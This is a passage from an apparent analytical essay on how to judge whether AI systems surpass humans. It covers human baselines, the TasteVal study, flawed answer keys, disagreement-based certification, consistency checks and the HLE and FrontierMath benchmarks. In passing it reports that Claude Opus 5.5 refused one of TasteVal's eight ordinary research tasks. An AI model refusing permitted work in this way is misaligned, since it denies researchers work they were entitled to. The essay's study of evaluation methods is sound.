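Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Kang and colleagues agree about matching the items, options and scoring, but their results show that nominally equal conditions can still favour the machine. One of their benchmarks, V*, has questions about small details in large images. Its published human accuracy is 98.95%, but their participants reached 60.6% at best, probably in part because a fixed-size screen made some details too small to see. A model that beats those participants may only have had a better view of the image. Kang and colleagues therefore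 recommend letting people zoom in or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

The comparison needs enough questions and enough people. More questions make each person's score more precise, and more people make the sample more likely to include someone close to the best. Giving three experts a thousand questions would measure those three very well but reveal little about the rest of their profession. When people grade the answers, there is a similar choice between more items and more raters. According to Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, more items help more than extra raters if the aim is to match a majority vote, but capturing real differences of opinion often takes more than ten raters per item.

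Readers can check all this only if the developer reports it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, and its rules on baselines would work in any domain. Under the standard, a developer should describe who the people were, how it recruited them, how it got them to perform well, what they scored and how their test differed from the AI's. If it used no human baseline, it should explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard, and found many details reported inconsistently and a few missing from all three. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it and still run a poor test.

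### TasteVal: 24 experts and eight research tasks

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of AI research, meets most of these requirements. It measures how well a researcher designs experiments and learns from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data for a language model, and kept them private so that no system could have seen them. They recruited 24 experts with directly relevant experience, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

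Each run had 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a processor widely used for AI work, and had to finish within 120 hours of starting. The expert or AI model described an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result, without being told whether a person or a model was directing it. The expert or model then decided what to try next. At least two experts attempted each task, each working alone and without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best expert attempt became the baseline.

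The main measure is the processor time the experts need to reach a given score, divided by the processor time the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest ratio, 2.3. If the best expert needed the full 40 hours to reach some score, the model would typically need about 17. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, because results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. It is also partly indirect. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and converted the result, because a direct comparison ignores any gains a model makes beyond the experts' best score. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks. Its ratio was 2.25 on the other seven, with the experts rescored on the same tasks.

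In one respect the comparison favored the experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn measured the model's average over six runs per task against the best of about three experts. Opus 5.5 still did better, which is good evidence that it uses experimental computing time more efficiently than capable individual researchers on tasks like these. But its final results were only slightly better, averaging 1.14 on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

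Because the coding agent is fixed, a model can't win merely by programming faster. But this also means the study doesn't compare complete researchers. Experts who normally write their own code, look through the data and notice odd behaviour along the way had to rely on written instructions and reports instead. An automatic monitor rejected about 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per run, against 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions were too vague. Rejections used no processor time, and the experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of processor time and the last ten. The experts were evidently still learning an unfamiliar way of working during the test.

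Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether working through the coding agent held back a model. Opus 4.8 had a ratio of 0.84 when it directed the agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference well within the noise. They report no such check for the experts, who seem more likely to have been held back. Letting a few experts write their own code, with the same processor budget, would show how much the arrangement affected their results.

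Unlike most research, each task also came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks, its ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried the harder version, and they would presumably have done worse on it too.

The study also didn't require anyone to choose what to investigate. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, which tests something closer to that. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the system must pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?* pointed out that the researchers could discuss and revise their scores, while the models could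 not, and that the researchers agreed no better than chance before the discussion. The reply accepted both points but defended varying the models' reasoning effort as the more principled way to test them. The objection still seems right to me as a matter of design, because the test compares a model working alone with a group of people who have conferred.

### Individuals and teams

A system can outscore every member of a team but not the team as a whole. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions in five subjects, and each of five specialists answers 90% correctly in their own subject and 30% in the others, for a total of 42%. A system that scores 80% in every subject outscores each specialist, but if the specialists divide up the questions by subject, they score 90% together.

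A team can also be more accurate than its members when they all know the same things. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. A system that is right 90% of the time would beat each person but lose to the vote. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, and a badly run team may do worse than its best member. The evaluator therefore has to test an actual team instead of calculating its accuracy from individual scores.

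TasteVal uses the best individual attempt on each task as its comparison. The experts worked separately, so they couldn't correct each other's mistakes or suggest ideas that others had missed. A natural next test would have three experts share one 40-hour budget, though that group would still be far smaller than the tens of thousands of coordinated experts in the definition that Genewein and colleagues prefer.

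*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses whole research communities as its standard. It gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what four communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This is useful evidence about whether models can anticipate a field, but weaker evidence about whether their ideas are worse, because an excellent proposal that no human group thought of would also score badly.

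### Reporting speed and cost separately

An average TasteVal run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary. The model was about 32 times cheaper, used processor time 2.3 times as efficiently and produced a final result 1.14 times as good. Reporting only one of these ratios would mislead readers about the other two.

Quality is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by intelligence. Cost depends on wages and electricity prices, so if researchers' salaries doubled, the model's cost advantage would nearly double even though neither side had become more intelligent. Speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, which is why Burnell and colleagues would measure it alongside mental abilities instead of counting it as one of them. Comparing speeds also requires care because elapsed time differs from working time. In TasteVal,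 the median model run took 48 hours of elapsed time, while the median expert spent 67 hours working, presumably spread over many more days.

Speed and cost still matter, because a system can often produce better work with more time and money. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its average final score rose from 1.11 to 1.29. That was higher than Opus 5.5's average, but the uncertainty is too large to rank the two, and this version of Opus 5.0 cost 42% more to run. An evaluator should therefore report quality at several fixed budgets of time and money. For the $9,000 that one expert's run costs, Opus 5.5 could make 32 attempts and submit the one that did best in validation. That would be a reasonable test of what the money buys, but it wouldn't compare one researcher with one run of the model.

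## Scoring answers when people cannot supply a reliable key

When an answer key records only what people believe, a system loses marks for being right where they are wrong. If 8% of the key is wrong, a perfect system scores about 92%. A system that repeats every mistake in the key scores 100%, although only 92% of its answers are right. Above 92%, a higher score means that the system repeats more of the key's mistakes or had access to the key.

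Real keys can be much worse than that. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues recruited physicists to check six physics benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists reviewed only questions on which graders had failed every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Three of these four drew on public sources such as exercises and examinations, and on those three the physicists blamed the question, the key or the grader for 148 of 152 apparent errors. In one case, the grading program gave the model no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, although this equals the key's answer of $\sqrt{6}P/18$. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the physicists repaired 29 and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

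Audits like this can also be biased. Reviewers who look only at failed answers never find questions where the model and the key make the same mistake, so their corrections can only raise the model's score. They may also defer to the model's answer once they have seen it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labelled quotations by theme, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from people who worked without its help. For one theme, it scored 0.28 against those labels and 0.82 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A physics answer leaves less room for suggestion, but reviewers should still work out their own answer before seeing the model's.

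Repairing a key also requires experts who can recognise the right answer when they see it. They may be unable to do so for some of the questions that a claim of superintelligence covers.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) describes a way to compare a model with people when nobody knows the true answers. It works for tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Several human annotators answer every item, and their answers give an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

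The upper limit comes from how often the annotators agree. Two annotators who are both right about an item must agree on it, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right about it too. This is plausible because easy items tend to be easy for everyone. Two annotators with accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ are then both right on at least a share $a_i a_j$ of the items, and must agree on at least that share. Averaging over all pairs of $K$ annotators gives

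$$\bar a^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_i a_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_{ij} = U^2$$

Here $\bar a$ is the annotators' average accuracy, $A_{ij}$ is the share of items on which annotators $i$ and $j$ agree, and $U$ is the upper limit. The sums include each annotator paired with themselves, where $A_{ii} = 1$.

Suppose there are three annotators, and each pair agrees on 80% of items. The sum has nine terms, of which three are 1 and six are 0.80. Their average is 0.867, and its square root is 0.931, so the average annotator is right at most 93.1% of the time.

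The lower limit on the model's accuracy is the rate at which it agrees with the annotators' majority. Some of that agreement may be shared mistakes. But Xu and colleagues assume that where the majority is wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one, including the majority's. There are then at least as many items where the model is right and the majority is wrong as there are shared mistakes, so the model's accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement.

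For example, suppose the majority is right on 900 of 1,000 items, and the model matches it on 860 of those. On the other 100 items, the model gives the right answer 50 times, the majority's wrong answer 30 times and some other wrong answer 20 times. Overall, the model agrees with the majority on 890 items and is right on 910.

A model that agrees with the majority on 95% of items would then beat the three annotators above, whose upper limit is 93.1%. These are measurements from a limited number of items, though, so the difference could be luck. Xu and colleagues calculate a confidence score

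$$S = 1 - e^{-2Nt_u^2} - e^{-2Nt_l^2}, \qquad \text{where } L_N - t_l = \sqrt{U_N^2 + t_u}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $U_N$ is the measured upper limit for people, and $L_N$ is the model's measured agreement with the majority. The allowance $t_u$ is for the annotators' average agreement coming out too low by luck, and $t_l$ is for the model's agreement coming out too high. Each exponential limits the probability that luck exceeded its allowance. The equation on the right makes the two allowances together account for the model's whole lead.

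The simpler of Xu and colleagues' two rules sets $t_u$ to half the lead. In the example, this makes $t_u$ about 0.0095 and $t_l$ about 0.0139. With 10,000 items, the exponentials are 0.163 and 0.020, so the confidence is about 0.82. With 40,000 items, it is above 0.999. Dividing the lead optimally between the allowances raises the confidence for 10,000 items to about 0.91.

These scores cover only luck in the choice of items. If either assumption is false, testing more items will not fix it.

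Xu and colleagues applied the method to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 10,000 items and five annotators per item. A 2020 model called SemBERT agreed with the key 91.9% of the time, and they gave it a confidence of 0.9999. They used an upper limit of 87.9% for people, calculated without pairing each annotator with themselves. That limit is safe only if the annotators are about equally accurate, which is plausible when each item goes to random members of a large pool of workers. With the more cautious limit of 90.4%, the same formula gives a confidence of only about 0.71, even with the best division of the lead.

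### Models that have learned people's mistakes

The assumption about the model's mistakes seems mild, and Xu and colleagues point out that even random guessing satisfies it. They also tested it on computer-generated images, where they knew the true answers. Ten online workers chose the most common shape in each of 100 images of coloured shapes. On the images that the majority got wrong, a weak image-recognition model was right 57.9% of the time and a stronger one 89.5%. But those models had learned from computer-generated images, presumably with correct labels, so they could not pick up people's mistakes the way a language model can from text that people wrote.

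The method can fail badly if a model shares those mistakes. Suppose three annotators all answer the same 70% of items correctly. On the other 30%, two of them share a misconception and the third is right, and each annotator is the exception equally often. Every pair agrees on 80% of items, as before, so the upper limit is still 93.1%. Each annotator is right on 80% of items, and the majority answer is right on 70%. A model that has learned the misconception could agree with the majority on 95% of items while being right on only 75%. With 40,000 items, the method would give a confidence above 0.999 that this model beats the average annotator, although the model is less accurate.

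Language models tend to make the same mistakes as people. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested models on 3,202 multiple-choice questions that students had answered. When a model got a question wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer about 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong options. This casts doubt on the assumption but doesn't refute it, because a model could pick the students' most common wrong answer whenever it errs and still be right on most of the questions that students get wrong. The models tested were also much weaker than today's.

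Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true answers to check the assumptions. Many are needed, because only items where the majority is wrong can test whether the model favours the majority's mistakes. If the majority is wrong on 8% of items, 500 items with known answers will include only about 40 that can be used for this test.

Replacing the human annotators with other AI models doesn't help much, because models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across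 Models* (2026) read two models' internal activity instead of their written answers. This reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came from better accuracy, and the two models' errors were no more independent than before.

Even when both assumptions hold, the method compares the model only with the average annotator. If three annotators are right 99%, 85% and 80% of the time, their average is 88%. A model that is right 93% of the time would be more accurate than the average but less accurate than the best annotator.

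The method can also miss a system that is far better than people. If the majority is wrong on 8% of items, a perfect system would agree with it only 92% of the time. This is below the 93.1% limit in the example, so the method could not certify the system. The more often a system is right where the majority is wrong, the more the method underestimates it.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists who each know only part of the answer, instead of relying on the majority. Suppose each question asks which of four organs is causing a patient's symptoms. A heart specialist may not know which organ it is but can often rule out the heart. The evaluator sends each question to a randomly chosen specialist and keeps the cases in which the specialist rules out their own organ. In those cases, a wrong answer from the model names the excluded organ one time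 in three, so if specialists rule out the model's answer in 5% of cases, the model is wrong in about 15%. This lets people score answers that none of them could give, but it fails if the model knows more about hearts than the heart specialist does.

### Consistency checks

An evaluator can sometimes tell that a set of answers contains a mistake without knowing which answer is wrong. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general test. The evaluator asks the system questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then looks for answers that break the relation.

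Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where programs are clearly better than people. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. When they rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After the move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

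Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela more inconsistent found up to nine times more failures than random sampling did.

To test forecasting, Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models about events whose outcomes were still unknown. The table gives the share of tests in which a model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the rule about opposites, this means the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to more than 120% or less than 80%.

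| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A quantity that can only rise, or only fall, does so in the forecasts | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Probabilities of related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule applies here because the probability that events A and B both happen equals the probability of B times the probability of A given B, and also the probability of A times the probability of B given A. GPT-4 did much better than the older model on the simpler rules but only a little better on Bayes' rule. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the large failures when questions were reworded.

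The legal tests also produced contradictions. One model predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. When Fluri and colleagues reworded the fact that the model gave the most weight, without changing its meaning, the model switched to predicting a violation in half of the cases where it had predicted none. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when they made the same suspect's criminal record worse.

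The language models in these tests are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The chess result is more relevant to superintelligence, because Leela plays better than any human and still makes mistakes that a beginner can detect. A failed check shows that an answer is wrong, but not that people would do better. To find out whether they would, an evaluator has to test people with the same checks.

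Passing the checks proves even less, because a chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all the chess checks and still be useless. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) notes that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes several of the forecasting checks.

Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. If the forecaster will trade at those odds, someone can sell it a 60-cent bet on each party, pay out one dollar whichever party wins, and keep 20 cents. Their actual measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%, where an error of ten percentage points can matter much more than near 50%.

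Several of the ten rules helped to identify the more accurate forecasters. The best was a rule about conditional probabilities. Violations of it had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rule about opposites was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Better models tend to be more accurate and more consistent, which explains part of these correlations.

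More consistent forecasts may not be more accurate when a developer aims for consistency directly. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to obey certain consistency rules. The forecasts obeyed those rules better, but they did not become reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules. An evaluator should therefore keep some rules secret from the developer.

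### The efficiency criterion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a criterion based on whether anyone can predict a system's errors. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the website Arbital, defines two kinds of efficiency. A system is epistemically efficient relative to an observer, in a given domain, if the observer cannot predict the direction of its errors. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy the observer can think of. A system that was efficient in both ways relative to all of humanity, in every domain, would be "almost surely superintelligent".

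The criterion does not require perfect knowledge. A superintelligence might be wrong about the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if people could work out in advance that its estimate would be 10% too high, it should be able to follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate.

Market prices are a familiar example. When an investment fund learns good news about a company, it buys shares until the rising price leaves no more profit to be made from the news. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that this is why few people can predict short-term changes in the price of a heavily traded share. The price may turn out to be badly wrong, but it is hard to know beforehand whether it is too high or too low.

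The comparison between an AI system and a market has limits. Traders can profit by finding and correcting predictable errors in a price, but no similar mechanism corrects an AI system's estimates unless someone builds one. Markets also estimate prices but don't choose strategies, and Arbital notes that nobody knows how to get a market to design a nuclear power plant.

Efficiency is harder to achieve than being better on average. A moderately better chess player will usually beat you but will still make some mistakes you can recognise. If you can never find such a mistake, the gap is probably much larger. This partly specifies what "greatly exceeds" means in Bostrom's definition. According to Arbital, modern chess programs are efficient relative to ordinary players but not to all of humanity, because a strong player with enough time may still find a better move. Leela's rook move shows that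 a program can be far stronger than people and still make a recognisable mistake.

An evaluator could test epistemic efficiency with forecasts. Suppose a system estimates 400 quantities that nobody knows yet, such as next year's wheat harvest in various countries. Experts see each estimate and predict whether the true figure will be higher or lower. By guessing, they would be right about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If they are right on 232, or 58%, that is more than three standard errors above chance, so the system is probably not efficient relative to them.

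The system must give its median estimate, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. If it gives averages instead, the experts may win without having any information the system lacks. Earthquake damage, for example, is small in most years and enormous in a few, so it is usually below its long-run average. The errors must also be largely independent, because one drought could make a hundred harvest estimates wrong in the same direction.

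A failed consistency check can also be a failure of efficiency. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning, anyone can predict that the probabilities are too high in total, even without knowing which party will win.

The experts' failure to predict the system's errors would be weaker evidence. No one can predict the errors of a program that always gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, but the program is not intelligent. The test is informative only where experts know something that a worse system would miss. Even there, unpredictable errors may mean only that the system knows everything relevant that the experts know.

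The criterion is also too strict to serve as a definition. A reader of the Arbital article objected that most discussions concern systems smarter than people in some ways, and that neither the dangers nor the economic value of AI changes sharply when a system becomes smarter in every way. A system that far surpassed people in nearly every field but had one predictable bias could still count as superintelligent under Bostrom's definition.

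People can misuse the idea by assuming that a system is efficient and then treating each apparent mistake as a sign of hidden wisdom, so that no result could count against the assumption. To prevent this, the experts should record their predictions before the truth is known, and the evaluator should count every prediction.

### Keys that need no human judgement

Some domains don't rely on human opinion to decide whether an answer is right. In a game, the rules determine who wins, so people can recognise a program that plays better than they do even if they don't understand its moves. They still have to choose its opponents carefully. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks whether a chess program would be good at chess if it could beat the world champion but lose to an amateur. In Go, simple strategies designed to exploit particular programs have beaten systems that were far above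 human level. Evaluators should therefore include opponents who study the system for weaknesses.

Proof checkers such as Lean are programs that verify mathematical proofs. The author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a precise formal language, and the checker accepts each step only if it follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules.

For instance, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even first defines an even number as one that equals $2k$ for some whole number $k$. If $a = 2m$ and $b = 2n$, then $a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n)$. The checker confirms that the last equality follows from a known law of arithmetic, that $m + n$ is a whole number and that the result fits the definition. A textbook would skip most of these steps, but a formal proof has to include them or use another program to fill them in.

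Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system found it, and even if nobody understands it. A small central program called the kernel does the final checking. Errors in the much larger programs that help people write proofs do no harm, because the kernel rejects any invalid step they produce. The kernel itself could contain an error, but it is small enough for experts to study closely, and a second, independently written checker can verify the same proof.

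The weak point is usually the statement of the theorem, because a checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, since natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended. Lean also lets users add axioms or leave gaps in a proof, although it can list any that the proof relies on. A mathematician therefore has to read the theorem, its definitions and that list. This is often far less work than reading the whole proof, and it requires much less ability than finding one.

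In the natural sciences, an experiment can provide the key. If a system predicts the melting point of a new alloy, a laboratory can make the alloy and check the prediction, even if every metallurgist expected a different result. However, measurement error limits how well an experiment can separate two good predictors. If an instrument is typically off by five degrees, it takes many measurements to show that a system with an average error of one degree is better than a specialist with an average error of two. If the instrument has a constant bias, even many measurements may never show this. Many important experiments are also slow, expensive or unethical.

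Evaluators can score forecasts against later events if someone recorded the forecasts and the rules for deciding the outcomes in advance. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so evaluators need many forecasts to judge whether a system's probabilities are accurate. For distant events, the wait may be too long for the scores to be useful. Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028 so that people could compare forecasters before then.

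Sometimes a forecast changes the event it predicts. If a system predicts a bank failure and the government rescues the bank, the forecast looks wrong even though it may have been right about what would have happened without the rescue. Bail decisions have a similar problem, because no one can observe whether a jailed suspect would have committed a crime if released. The evaluator has outcomes only for released suspects, who probably differ from the others in ways that the court file does not record.

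## What breadth and accuracy on hard questions show

The simplest argument that superintelligence already exists is that language models pass exams no person could pass. A good physicist may know some chemistry, but nobody can answer expert questions in physics, contract law, Biblical Hebrew and the anatomy of hummingbirds. The people who wrote the exams were looking for questions that AI could not answer, yet the models' scores still rose. If a student did this well in a hundred subjects, most people would call that student the cleverest person alive. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance alone, so it doesn't matter whether a model reasons as people do.

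Two benchmarks provide the best evidence for this argument. One is very broad, and the other is extremely hard.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Scale AI says the organisers later removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web and replaced some of them with questions from a reserve.

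*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. The score was low partly because the organisers had removed questions that the models of the time could answer. It was also close to what guessing would achieve. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that 24% of the text-only questions are multiple choice, so a program that guessed among five options on those would score almost 5%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported that Google's Gemini 3 had reached 48.4% by February 2026. In November Anthropic announced a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools.

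No individual could come near that score. A specialist who correctly answers 90% of the questions in a field that makes up 3% of the exam, and 5% of the rest, scores less than 8% overall. But the total score is a poor measure of breadth, because mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. A model that correctly answered every mathematics question and only half of the others would score about 70%.

HLE's answer key also has many errors, and the organisers' method of choosing questions probably added to them. The organisers kept questions that the models failed, and a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models can answer 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 submissions, the organisers would keep 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so about 21% of the exam's official answers would be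 wrong. Specialists reviewed the remaining questions, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then checked the whole exam, keeping 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. If the corrections made little difference to scores on the other questions, the faulty ones were very roughly a quarter of the total. Many of the other repairs presumably concerned the worked solutions, which don't affect a model's score.

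Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops its own language models, and they used models' answers to help find suspicious questions. Their corrections may therefore favour the answers that models tend to give, although human specialists made the final decisions.

If a quarter of the original answer key is faulty, a perfect system that didn't know the key might not score much above 74.2%. The errors also cast doubt on the usual human comparison. Live Science reports that experts score about 90% in their own fields, but independent experts could hardly match the key that often if so much of it were wrong.

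The organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but on knowledge Opus 5.5 scored only 58% and Astra 50%. The lower knowledge scores slightly weaken the argument from breadth, which relies on how much the models know. The models still know far more than any one person, but the right group of specialists might do better on the knowledge half.

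### FrontierMath

Epoch AI commissioned mathematicians to write original, unpublished problems for FrontierMath. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, usually a number or formula too complicated to guess. Tier 4, the hardest of the four levels, began with about 50 research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist weeks to solve.

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the model had solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

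OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions when Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. The difference was not statistically significant, and it gives no reason to think that OpenAI's access raised the score.

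People have done much worse on FrontierMath's easier levels, at least under time pressure. In 2025 Epoch AI gave 23 of these problems to eight teams of strong students and specialists. In four and a half hours the average team solved 19%, and all the teams together solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model by today's standards, solved 22%. The teams would surely have done better with a week, but Tier 4 is harder and covers many fields, so we can safely assume that no individual would get close to 97.6% on it in any reasonable time.

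However, mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so together they would score 100%, apart from any mistakes in the key. A benchmark whose key comes from people cannot include a problem that no person or group could solve. It can therefore show that a system outperforms every individual, or works faster than a group, but not that it can solve problems that a whole research field can't.

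### What an exam score measures

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in a 1955 article. A construct is something, such as anxiety or intelligence, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. To find out whether a test of mathematical ability is valid, they might check whether high scorers also do well at other mathematical work, and whether the score depends too much on something else, such as reading speed.

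A law exam covers only a small part of what lawyers do. It is useful because people who can learn that much law can usually learn the rest of the job, and it can leave out abilities every human candidate already has, such as remembering yesterday's meeting or counting the people in a room. A language model can learn from more legal text than anyone could read and still lack one of these abilities. It would deserve its exam score, but the score would predict its work as a lawyer less well than a person's score does.

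HLE and FrontierMath also leave out parts of intellectual work that people value. Whoever wrote each question has already chosen the problem, stated it clearly and made sure that it has an answer. A researcher has to decide which of a hundred possible problems is worth a year of work, and may discover after six months that the question made no sense. Neither exam requires a model to keep a long project on course, or to get better at a job by doing it. Phan and colleagues write that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a system could do research independently or that it was AGI.

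The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) attributes the rising scores to improvement at the kinds of questions the exam contains. That is a fair warning against predicting too much from the scores. But those questions include graduate-level problems in a hundred subjects, and being good at all of them is an extraordinary ability even if it predicts nothing else. Some evidence suggests that this ability doesn't carry over fully to practical work. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent finished only 62.5% of the everyday office tasks in ShellBench.

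Even a test designed to measure adaptability can leave doubt about what produced the score. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. But Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the model came close to a perfect score with a custom adapter, extra software that connects it to the puzzles, and did much worse with the benchmark's standard testing software. The higher score is a real achievement of the model and adapter together. Whether it shows that the model can adapt to new situations depends on how much of the adapting people did when they wrote the adapter, and whether the same adapter would help with other kinds of puzzles.

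### Being right every time

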